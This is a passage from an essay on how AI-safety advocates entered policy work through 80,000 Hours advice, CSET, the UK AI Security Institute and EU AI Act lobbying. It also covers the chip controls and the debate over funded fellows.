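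People at MIRI began making their case in public too. Yudkowsky called for a halt in *TIME* magazine in 2023. Soon afterwards, in *Why AI Will Kill Us, Aligning LLMs, Nature of Intelligence, SciFi*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but added, "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." That November, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), addressed a US Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios" in his *Written statement*. Soares later put the argument to a foreign-policy audience on a Carnegie Endowment podcast with Jon Bateman.

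This doesn't mean they had come to trust governments. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the public, but when Patel asked whether anyone in government who seemed to understand the problem in broad terms had contacted him, he said no. MIRI's people had also become very pessimistic about the technical work. Around the time of Soares's post, one of them guessed that the first developer of human-level AI would have almost no chance of making it safe. Someone who believes that would think a political solution worth trying even if it had a poor chance of success.

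### Where the positions disagree

The biggest disagreement is about whether states can and will steer AI companies. The government side would have clear support if a state made a leading company delay, change or withdraw a system it wanted to release. A voluntary pledge is much weaker evidence, because the company might have done the same thing anyway. Leung's argument would gain support if companies kept their own safety rules when those became expensive, and Soares's if AI did serious, visible harm and governments still did nothing useful. Governments may well face that test before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later forum post, gives reasons to expect visible failures first, including the uneven abilities of AI systems and the possibility that progress is slower than early researchers feared.

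Even if states can act, the new recruits may not have enough influence by the time it matters. Researchers could check this by tracking how many of the people who entered between 2017 and 2020 had a say in an important decision about AI, and at what rank. Counting only senior posts would be a mistake. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* includes a first-person account of recognizing ChatGPT's significance immediately, after years of working out what such a system would mean for safety. A junior official with that preparation could be very useful in a crisis, but only if a superior listened, so researchers would also need to know whose advice decision-makers took.

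The positions also differ on how much harm early action does. Flynn feared laws that nobody could undo. The MIRI employee who was pessimistic about the first developers thought the strictest rules would probably appear where developers were already most careful, and so slow down the wrong people. The employee guessed that a frightening AI accident in 2023 would have an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better, but warned that these numbers were very unreliable.

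Better evidence would come from comparing places that regulated early with places that waited, to see whether legislators corrected their mistakes and whether the work moved to less careful companies. Some of the harm would still be hard to see. Clark told 80,000 Hours that a really bad outcome in this field usually means a classified budget has grown massively. If talk about AI risk had helped to start a military programme, the people responsible might never hear about it.

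The hardest question to settle is where one more person adds most, because the answer depends on who would otherwise have had the job. Employers could say how far the second-best candidate fell short, and researchers could look at what changed when a particular person left. For company policy staff, useful evidence would be launches that they delayed or changed against the company's commercial interest. For technical researchers, it would be methods that the leading developers adopted and would not have found soon anyway. The results would still be averages over people with very different talents, and a good mathematician who hates meetings would probably do little for AI safety in a Senate office. Brundage advised people considering government to think hard about their own comparative advantage.

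## How many people changed course, and what happened in Washington

80,000 Hours reviewed its results every year and tried to count the people who had changed careers because of it. Those reviews are the best record of how many readers acted on the policy advice. The reviews through 2018 describe only a handful of moves into AI policy, mostly to research groups and graduate schools. The people with the best-known careers in Washington were already in the field before 80,000 Hours recommended it.

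### What 80,000 Hours counted

80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes", cases where somebody reported switching plans because of its help and expected to do more good as a result. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists 1,410 for the year, but more than half got the lowest rating, which covered changes such as choosing a different graduate programme. Staff gave 50 changes a rating of 10, the highest at the time, compared with 19 changes the year before.

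The review describes five people under AI policy and strategy. Two already worked in government and, after reading Brundage's guide and talking to staff, planned to focus more on AI safety. The other three were at leading universities and had switched their research to AI policy. None of the five had newly entered government. By comparison, more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming for technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours.

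That is weak evidence about the effect of the policy advice, which was only a few months old. On average, people took about two years from first using the website to reporting a large change, so most of the people in the 2017 count had started reading in about 2015, when the advice was to do technical research or donate. Any effect of the policy advice should mostly show up from 2019 onwards.

At the end of 2017 the organisation split the top category into ratings of 10, 100 and 1,000. A change rated 100 meant a promising post in a priority path, such as AI strategy research at FHI or OpenAI. A change rated 10 often meant roughly a one in ten chance of getting such a post. Entry-level policy jobs aimed at a pressing problem were usually rated 10. The yearly totals come from the review for 2018 and cover all careers, not just AI.

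| Year | Rated 10 | Rated 100 | Rated 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2016 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2018 | 38 | 10 | 0 |

Some people were counted twice, because a change that moved up a category was counted again in the new one. The scale also reflected priorities, since it rated one research post at FHI as equal to ten junior jobs in a government department while Bowerman was preparing an article that called for hundreds of people to go into government.

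According to 80,000 Hours, Bowerman had advised 46 people on AI policy by the end of 2018. The organisation expected about a fifth of the people it coached in 2017 to make a large change within 18 months. At that rate, about nine of those 46 people would make one. Some readers surely changed course without talking to an adviser, since just over half of those who made a change rated 10 in 2018 gave online research as the main cause. But even if the real number was two or three times higher, it would have taken many years to reach the 200 entrants in Bowerman's calculation.

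*80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reports 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones for 2020, but the summary doesn't divide them by career, so they are little help in counting the people who moved into policy. Benjamin Todd, who ran the organisation, thought it had produced fewer changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a bigger budget. His leading explanation was that the website's audience had grown so fast from 2015 to 2017 that it briefly reached many people who were easy to persuade.

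Nobody can say exactly how many people entered AI policy between 2017 and 2020 because of this advice, but a few dozen seems a reasonable guess. 80,000 Hours still described a network of more than a hundred people in AI policy as something it might help build if the organization grew about fivefold.

### Did the advice cause the moves?

The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. 80,000 Hours (2019) describes Cullen O'Keefe, who worked with Leung and Fischer on *AI Policy Levers*. O'Keefe was at Harvard Law School and planned either to earn to give in corporate law or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017, an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job at GovAI. Both O'Keefe and 80,000 Hours thought this would have been quite unlikely otherwise.

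Other cases are less clear. Michael Page was a lawyer who gave away part of his salary until an 80,000 Hours article on talent gaps persuaded him to work on the problems directly. He managed staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and then joined CSET. He estimated that he moved into direct work two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours. Caleb W. was already a policy adviser in the New Zealand government and wanted to work on existential risk when 80,000 Hours helped him toward a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington. He estimated that there was a less than 50% chance he would have been on that path anyway.

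A new career, an earlier start, and a better version of an existing plan are different effects. An earlier start could matter a lot if the important decisions came in the early 2020s, but hardly at all if they came in 2045.

Credit for a career change is also hard to divide when more than one group helped. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an imaginary person called Sally, who changes career after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. Each group can truthfully claim the whole change if she needed both, but neither can claim any of it if either group's help would have been enough on its own. O'Keefe's move looks like the first case, because it needed an adviser to suggest the idea and GovAI to offer the job.

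80,000 Hours tried to account for all this by discounting the value of each change, sometimes by less than 20% and sometimes by more than 80%. These discounts relied heavily on the judgement of staff who were assessing their own work, partly using what the people they had helped told them. The reviews were also fundraising documents. 80,000 Hours published the 2018 review only after some of the largest donors had responded, and 80,000 Hours (2020) says the same of the 2019 review.

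Still, the organisation did report bad news in its reviews. In 2018 it downgraded seven changes that it had earlier rated at 10, and it started recording cases where it had made somebody's career worse. It asked donors to make their own assessments, and warned that its programmes could easily be much less cost-effective than it believed.

The surveys of effective altruists measured how people found the movement, not how many went into AI policy. In the 2018 survey, 25% of the people who had joined that year said they first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, compared with 9% of those who joined in 2016. 80,000 Hours was becoming a major recruiter for the movement, but a person can discover effective altruism on its website and go on to run a malaria charity. In a separate survey, only 2 of 29 leaders said 80,000 Hours had helped to get them involved.

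I'd put most weight on the money when asking what else was going on.

Open Philanthropy supplied half of what 80,000 Hours raised in 2017, and it soon paid for many of the new jobs too. Someone who read the advice in 2017 could join a Washington think tank in 2019 only because the think tank existed. The field was growing because a large funder had chosen to expand it, and some of the same people would probably have entered it whatever the career guides said.

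### Not many places to go

In July 2019 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 70 vacancies in AI strategy and governance. The organization's newsletter had 210,000 recipients at the end of 2018. If only one in a thousand of them wanted such a job, there would be three applicants for every vacancy, not counting people who had never heard of effective altruism. More than 1,000 people were also waiting for individual advice.

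Bowerman surveyed 134 people in the movement about what was keeping them out of AI policy. The main obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and of funding. His January 2019 article addressed the lack of information but could do little about credentials or funding. 80,000 Hours considered setting up an AI policy scholarship but gave it a low priority.

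80,000 Hours was also promoting careers in operations management, and Wiblin told podcast listeners in 2019 that its articles and interviews had encouraged enough people into operations to make the job market more competitive than a year earlier. The job board listed 113 operations vacancies at the time, more than in AI policy. 80,000 Hours also worried about demoralising readers who couldn't get into the careers it recommended.

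One of Bowerman's best points was that the federal government was much larger than this small job market. But hardly any government offices dealt with advanced AI, so a 25-year-old couldn't simply join one. Many people told 80,000 Hours that the field needed senior people more than junior ones. 80,000 Hours agreed that this was often the bigger bottleneck, and admitted that its advice appealed mostly to people under 30.

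### A think tank for national security

CSET opened at Georgetown in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest grant Open Philanthropy had made. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Several of his colleagues came from AI-risk circles, including Toner from Open Philanthropy, Page from OpenAI and Flynn from FHI.

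Toner explained in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) why CSET would spend its first couple of years on AI and national security. AI was gradually changing how armed forces and intelligence agencies work, she said, and getting the government's response wrong could be really bad. She and her colleagues thought too few people were analysing the details.

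Toner's account of a recent hearing suggests another advantage, that this audience was already asking questions. Before she testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body set up by Congress, it sent her questions so close to CSET's existing work that she could take answers from her colleagues' draft reports. Think tanks get much of their influence by having answers ready when officials need them. The commissioners' questions impressed Toner, though she couldn't tell how much of the credit belonged to their staff.

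Toner thought Congress had created the commission, around the time China joined the World Trade Organization, to look for risks in dealing with China. Its members wanted to know whether to impose restrictions. The drawback of talking to them was that their job was to think about strategic advantage, and Brundage and Dafoe had both worried that discussing AI in those terms with officials could help start a race.

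Toner mostly argued against containment. She told the commission that it would make mistakes if it treated AI as a "widget" to lock inside US borders, like a rocket or an aircraft. Researchers shared almost all their results on the internet, and companies gave away the software that others used to build AI. She suggested to Wiblin that people test statements about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether they still make sense. A plan to stop China from getting advanced statistics would fail this test. She also thought talk of an AI arms race was premature, and that immigration was the main policy area that AI should affect at that point.

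Toner had a modest view of what one person in government could do. She thought someone could improve a decision by bringing slightly different considerations to it, without a detailed long-term plan. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Robert Caro's account, Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought about the effects on civilians more than the others in the room did. Toner's view was close to what federal employees had told Bowerman about stopping bad ideas. Working this way also takes far less research than Flynn had asked for.

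### How a fellowship puts someone in an office

Fellowships dealt with the funding problem that Bowerman's survey had found. Congressional offices have small budgets and few staff, and they usually can't afford to hire someone who knows about machine learning. In a fellowship, a foundation or company funds a non-profit, which chooses the fellows and trains them in how Congress and the agencies work. The fellows then interview with offices that want one. If both sides agree, the fellow works there for about a year, supervised by the office and paid by the non-profit. Afterwards the office may hire the fellow, or the fellow may use contacts made there to get a job at an agency, a committee or a think tank.

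Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and some non-profits lend employees to the government for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. The employees can stay on their home institution's payroll.

Similar programmes had long brought experts from other fields into government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and grew to support more than 200 fellows a year across the government. TechCongress started sending technologists to Congress in 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, was much closer to the network described here. One of its founders, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at FHI and CSET. Programmes like Horizon's had far smaller cohorts than AAAS, but even a dozen fellows can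 matter because only a few offices write bills about AI.

Horizon opened five years after Brundage's guide, so someone who wanted to move to Washington in 2018 had fewer and less specialised routes than people had later, which matters when judging the original advice.

### Four careers

Matheny doesn't count as someone who switched to policy. He wrote about reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, joined IARPA in 2009 and had already stepped down as its director when CSET opened. In 2021 he moved to the White House to work on technology and national security, and in 2022 he became president of RAND, a think tank much older and larger than CSET.

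Ben Buchanan studied cyber conflict and had written a book about it before joining Georgetown. He led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the Biden White House in 2021, and later became its special adviser on AI. He is a good example of the expert adviser Bowerman had described, but he got there through an ordinary academic career in security.

Toner is closer to the sort of person the guides were written for. She studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, and later took a master's in security studies at Georgetown. Before helping to set up CSET, she spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate. But she was already advising policymakers for Open Philanthropy when others were just starting to read the guides, and she had contributed to the advice herself by commenting on a draft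 of Brundage's guide.

Flynn had written in 2017 that trying for high office was worthwhile even at poor odds. In 2022, after leaving CSET, he followed his own advice and ran for Congress in Oregon, mainly on preventing pandemics. A political committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a prominent effective altruist, spent more than $10 million supporting him, but he lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas. One defeat doesn't disprove his 2017 claim, but it suggests that voters were harder to win over with money than the campaign's backers had hoped.

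All four were already in AI policy or a neighbouring field by 2017. Their careers show that people who took AI risk seriously could get close to power in Washington within a few years, but they are almost no evidence of what happened to a reader who started with no background in the field. O'Keefe's career is better evidence of that, and it led to a research institute and an AI company.

### The chip controls of October 2022

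On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exporting the most advanced AI chips to China, and it was expected to refuse most applications. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce those chips. This is the largest policy that people from this network plausibly influenced.

Toner's argument against containing AI doesn't apply to advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In an April 2020 paper for Brookings, Flynn and Saif Khan of CSET pointed out that China depended on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for the machines in its chip factories. They recommended restricting the machines so that China would have to keep buying advanced chips from democracies, which could then refuse to supply particular users, such as the armed forces. The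 2022 rules followed the recommendation on machines, but withheld advanced chips from the whole country instead of only from particular users.

Khan later worked on technology at the National Security Council. Buchanan was working in the White House when the rules came out, and Matheny had left only that summer. Matheny had also served on the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking.

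That is a lot of overlap, but the controls might have happened anyway. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the best chipmaking machines. Both parties wanted to be tough on China, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. CSET's research probably helped officials see which machines and chips mattered, and may have led them to write the rules sooner.

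Toner has described how weak the reasoning in Washington could be. In a second interview with Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, she said one of the few things people could agree on was "China bad". A measure that would hurt China could win support without anyone settling exactly what it was for or how to tell whether it was working. That is a poor result for a network that had gone there to bring more careful thinking, even if one think tank could hardly have prevented it.

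It is harder to say whether the controls contributed to a race. The case against them is that they showed Beijing, more clearly than any speech, that Washington thought AI could be decisive. China put more money into its own chip industry, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. This looks much like the rival blocs Leung had predicted. By September 2025, Toner said the two governments were "barely talking at all" about AI, though they also had many other disputes.

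The argument for the 2022 controls is that a country with a long lead has time to be careful. If Chinese developers are two years behind, an American company can spend six months on testing without losing first place. But the rules didn't require any company to use the time that way, and American companies were also racing one another. The fear in 2017 was that officials would listen to the argument about strategic advantage and ignore the one about safety. The controls matched that fear fairly well, since they restricted a rival and placed no requirements on developers at home.

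### Politico and the funded fellows

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices and committees and in federal departments. Critics told him that the fellows' interest in distant catastrophes would distract Congress from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also thought the policies favoured by people in this network, such as licences for advanced AI, would protect the leading companies from competition. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested in Anthropic.

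Horizon replied that it was independent of its funders and that the fellows worked for the offices that hosted them. Scientific societies had used similar arrangements for decades. That December, Bordelon reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were funding another group of congressional AI fellows through AAAS. In a third article, he wrote that RAND had helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

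The strongest part of the criticism is that a fellow who hopes for a later job in the same small field has a reason to keep its main funder happy, even if nobody gives any instructions. The evidence that fellows influenced policy is weak. Politico showed who paid them and where they worked, but not that a particular bill would have been different without them. 80,000 Hours had the same difficulty in its reviews. It could record that someone had taken a job but had to guess what difference that made.

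More openness about funding would have helped. Bowerman's article had invited Americans to get in touch about moving into government, so the plan was never secret. But a constituent who met a congressional aide in 2023 might not have known that a foundation paid the aide's salary.

### After the change of administration

Buchanan and the other political appointees left when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, as 80,000 Hours had warned appointees would. The next month, President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which Bowerman's article had recommended as a way into government. That October, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it. By then, Anthropic had hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at CSET before running technology policy at Biden's National Security Council.

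The institutions outside government lasted better. Toner now runs CSET, and in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* she says one of CSET's founding goals was to show other think tanks a different way to operate. She points to RAND's large effort on emerging technology and to the translations and data visualisations at CSIS, another Washington institute. Think tanks can partly solve the problem of short administrations by employing experts while their party is out of power. Those experts can still publish and testify, though they no longer draft the rules.

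Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024. The organisation says it decided in early 2025 to put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

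## What happened in London and Brussels

Bowerman's article was for US citizens, and most Europeans could never hold the posts it recommended. When 80,000 Hours announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, a reader asked whether similar work in the European Union might suit non-Americans. Someone replied that it was probably valuable, but that "few (if any) of the world's very top AI companies" were based there. DeepMind was the exception, and Brexit was about to take it out of the EU. British citizens might do better to focus on British AI policy.

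This order of preference follows from the expectation that governments would have power over AI companies. If that power depended on having the companies in your territory, the US came first. Britain had DeepMind, but Google had owned it since 2014, so Britain came a distant second. The EU had a large market but little else that would give it power over the companies. Brundage's list of employers for long-term research includes none in Brussels.

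The usual argument for Brussels was the "Brussels effect", a term from the law professor Anu Bradford. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Bradford thought this happens when five conditions hold: the market is too big to abandon, the regulator is competent, it wants strict rules, companies can't avoid those rules by moving, and making a separate product for Europe is impractical. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI*, a forum post, applies this to two scenarios. If companies improve AI gradually and sell each version, all five conditions hold and European rules should spread. If governments and a few companies race towards a single enormous prize, as in the Manhattan Project, losing European customers won't worry them much.

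Sceptics again pointed to the lack of companies. *Argument against impact*, another forum post, names 11 European groups explicitly trying to build general AI. The German firm Aleph Alpha had raised about €30 million, SingularityNET had raised €41 million, and a third group seemed to have closed after its team left for a large technology company. The post fairly treats them as minor next to OpenAI and DeepMind, but it overlooks how hard a government might fight for a minor company.

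European readers also got less substantial advice. Langosco (2019) adapted parts of Bowerman's guide for *AI policy careers in the EU*, drew on interviews with people in EU institutions and national governments, and admitted to having no personal experience in the field. *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* lists contributions to the debate from 2019 to 2021.

### From the universities to Whitehall

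Britain had research groups before it had anywhere in government to send people. Besides FHI at Oxford, Cambridge had two. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) there in 2012. It roughly tripled between 2017 and early 2022, to about 28 people, many of whom worked on pandemics or other dangers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 and worked only on AI.

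People moved in both directions between these centres and politics. Haydn Belfield worked for the Labour Party in Parliament for several years before joining CSER in 2017. Markus Anderljung of GovAI spent a while on secondment to the Cabinet Office. A secondment is an easy way into government, much like the American scheme for lending university staff to agencies.

Cambridge students, working with CSER, set up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations in about 2017. Such groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers with no power to pass or amend laws. An outside organisation usually does the paperwork and gets regular contact with interested politicians. Sam Hilton, a former Treasury official who had organised effective altruists in London, ran much of the work. The group pressed Parliament to look at extreme risks, and a House of Lords committee on risk planning reported in December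 2021. By then there had been a pandemic, so it is hard to say how much credit the group deserves.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, began in 2019 under another name. Its co-founder Angus Mercer had been a civil servant in the international development department, and the centre aimed its work at current civil servants. Jess Whittlestone, who later led its AI work, had done research for 80,000 Hours in its early years and then worked at Cambridge.

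Graduates usually entered the British civil service through the Fast Stream, a scheme that moves recruits through several postings. A recruit could spend ten years there without working on AI, the same drawback Bowerman had found in Washington. But the civil service accepts Commonwealth citizens for many posts, which later mattered for Jade Leung, who is from New Zealand.

The best evidence of influence before 2023 is one sentence in the British government's National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which the government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. Very few governments had said this in an official document. The statement came with no budget, team or rules for companies.

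### The Taskforce hires researchers

The money came after ChatGPT's release, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023. According to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth chaired it, and by September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay that spring calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

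The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the Taskforce's second progress report, opens with a section on building an AI research team inside government, an unusual step for a ministry. The Taskforce hired machine learning researchers directly, without requiring them to rise through the civil service grades, and later advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service pay.

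Leung joined the government from OpenAI in October 2023. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she had led governance work at OpenAI after helping to found GovAI. She moved from a university to a company to government in about five years. In 2018 she had argued that companies should lead on governance, and her own career later became a test of the claim that people could move easily from a company into government.

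After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In an early progress report, it announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join Yarin Gal of Oxford as research directors. It also thanked David Krueger, a Cambridge academic known for his warnings about human extinction, for six months of help setting it up. About a year after the summit, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported having more than 30 technical researchers, with Leung as chief technology officer. On its recruitment pages, it later cited more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

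Leung plainly came from the circles that 80,000 Hours and FHI had been advising, and Krueger and Irving had been working on AI safety for years. Gal and Summerfield were established academics who would have had good careers anyway. The institute also needed ordinary officials who knew how to get a budget approved. London is therefore decent evidence that a few years of specialised research could lead to a senior government job, but poor evidence that a slow climb through the civil service could.

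The government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) that Leung would report directly to Keir Starmer and the science secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. That is about as close to power as Flynn could have hoped for in 2017. But an adviser has to work on the government's priorities as well as getting a say in them, and the announcement was mostly about economic growth and unlocking the benefits of AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited her with building the institute, but also with a deal with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres.

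Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on part-time as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

Funding kept growing under two more prime ministers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report from October 2026, reported an extra £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed another £165 million for defence against AI-enabled biological threats.

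### What the companies agreed to

Sunak said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed that governments should help test the most capable models before and after release, but neither promise was backed by law.

In a typical test, a company gives the institute access to a model, often days or weeks before launch. The institute's researchers check whether the model can help with things like hacking or making biological weapons, and try to get round its safeguards. They tell the company what they find, and the company decides how to respond. The institute said from the start that it was not a regulator. It doesn't certify models as safe and can't stop a launch.

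These terms soon proved weak. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies still hadn't let the institute test new models before release. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, called such testing a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In October 2026, AFP described the institute as testing the most powerful models before release.

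The AI Security Institute now has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as an expansion of their work together. Such memoranda set out intentions, and either side can usually withdraw. Companies had sensible reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and a better reputation with officials. But they could choose which models to share and how much time to allow for testing, so an institute that wants access to future models has a reason to be careful about how it criticises those it has tested.

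The dependence is also financial. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade body techUK, notes that the new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more than the £165 million the government is putting in.

The institute clearly has the prime minister's attention. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, set out their concerns at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw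 a line in the sand* (2026), he then asked AI companies to be transparent, which the institute has no legal power to require, and offered them its help with independent evaluation.

### The first arrivals in Brussels

Charlotte Stix joined the European Commission before anyone had written a guide to getting a job there. According to New America's *Charlotte Stix*, she was the youngest person ever to join the Commission's robotics and AI unit, where she oversaw €18 million of projects and helped with the EU's AI strategy. She then became a policy officer at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge and started a newsletter on European AI policy. According to Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Charlotte Stix*, she later coordinated the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which sat from 2018 to 2020.

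The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, including Tallinn. It first produced ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the European Commission says the group followed these with 33 recommendations on policy and investment. A coordinator organises the drafting but has no vote, so Stix shouldn't be credited with the content. The guidelines gave long-term dangers one short paragraph, with a footnote saying that many people found things like superintelligence unrealistic. Several of the seven requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness, reappeared in the AI Act as duties for high-risk systems.

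Stix later ran European policy outreach for OpenAI and then became head of AI governance at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could help our mental health*.

Two small non-profits did most of the lobbying that involved people in this network. The Future Society started at Harvard in 2014. Nicolas Moës, an economist who had worked at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, led its European work. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that Tallinn co-founded, hired Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk to work on the EU. Uuk also ran a newsletter and website that explained each new draft of the AI Act, and people with no interest in existential risk used both.

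A regular route for newcomers opened only in 2022, when the organisation Training for Good started a fellowship that prepared people for European technology policy and placed some in Brussels think tanks. The Commission had published its AI bill the year before, so the fellows joined a debate that was already well under way.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, as European law does for lifts and medical devices. Systems for screening job applicants or marking exams were high-risk, so their providers would have to check the data, keep records and allow for human oversight, while providers of systems for recommending films would have almost no duties.

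A language model has no single intended purpose. If a small firm in Lyon built a recruitment tool on a large American model, the 2021 text would have made the firm the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for data it had never seen. The company that trained the model would probably have had no duties, even though only that company could fix a fault in the model.

The Future of Life Institute made this point in its response to the Commission in August 2021, and asked legislators to cover general-purpose systems directly. But in November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, suggested a clause under which being on the market would not by itself bring such systems under the law. France took over the chair in 2022 and instead proposed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them for high-risk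 purposes.

The member states agreed on a common position in December 2022, the week after ChatGPT came out. It kept these duties but left the Commission to work out the details later. A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions.

The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version required developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling the models, whatever the customer planned to do with them. Importantly, these duties would now depend on the kind of model, so its developer couldn't avoid them by writing a disclaimer.

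Parliament, the member states and the Commission then had to agree on one text. They were discussing stricter duties for the most capable models when France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023. The three governments wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral, a new company whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which forum users had dismissed as too small to matter. Dafoe had warned in 2018 that governments would try to build national champions in AI, and France and Germany were now defending companies a tiny fraction of Google's size.

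Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after about three days of talks. The final law has two levels:

- Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give customers the information they need to use it lawfully, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of this.
- Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

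The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is roughly 60 times what AlphaGo Zero used, which was about 1.6 × 10²³ by the estimate Carey relied on in 2018. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as having systemic risk. Fines for providers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

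The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it came into force that August. The duties on general-purpose models took effect a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### How much the small groups contributed

Acting early helped the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 most lobbyists were arguing about facial recognition and the definition of AI, and few people outside the field had used a language model. The institute had a specific amendment and a simple reason for it. The Future Society also made a specific proposal in September 2023. Its blueprint would regulate general-purpose models in tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable, and the December deal also had tiers.

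Neither group was alone. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organisations, including several who thought talk of extinction was a distraction, signed a paper from the AI Now Institute arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. Small European software firms had an interest in shifting duties onto the American companies that supplied them. GovAI had been arguing for special rules on the most capable models, and Leung was a co-author of its *Frontier AI Regulation* paper. President Biden's executive order had also just used a compute threshold of its own.

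They faced a much larger lobby. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with industry. In June of that year, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had privately asked officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation.

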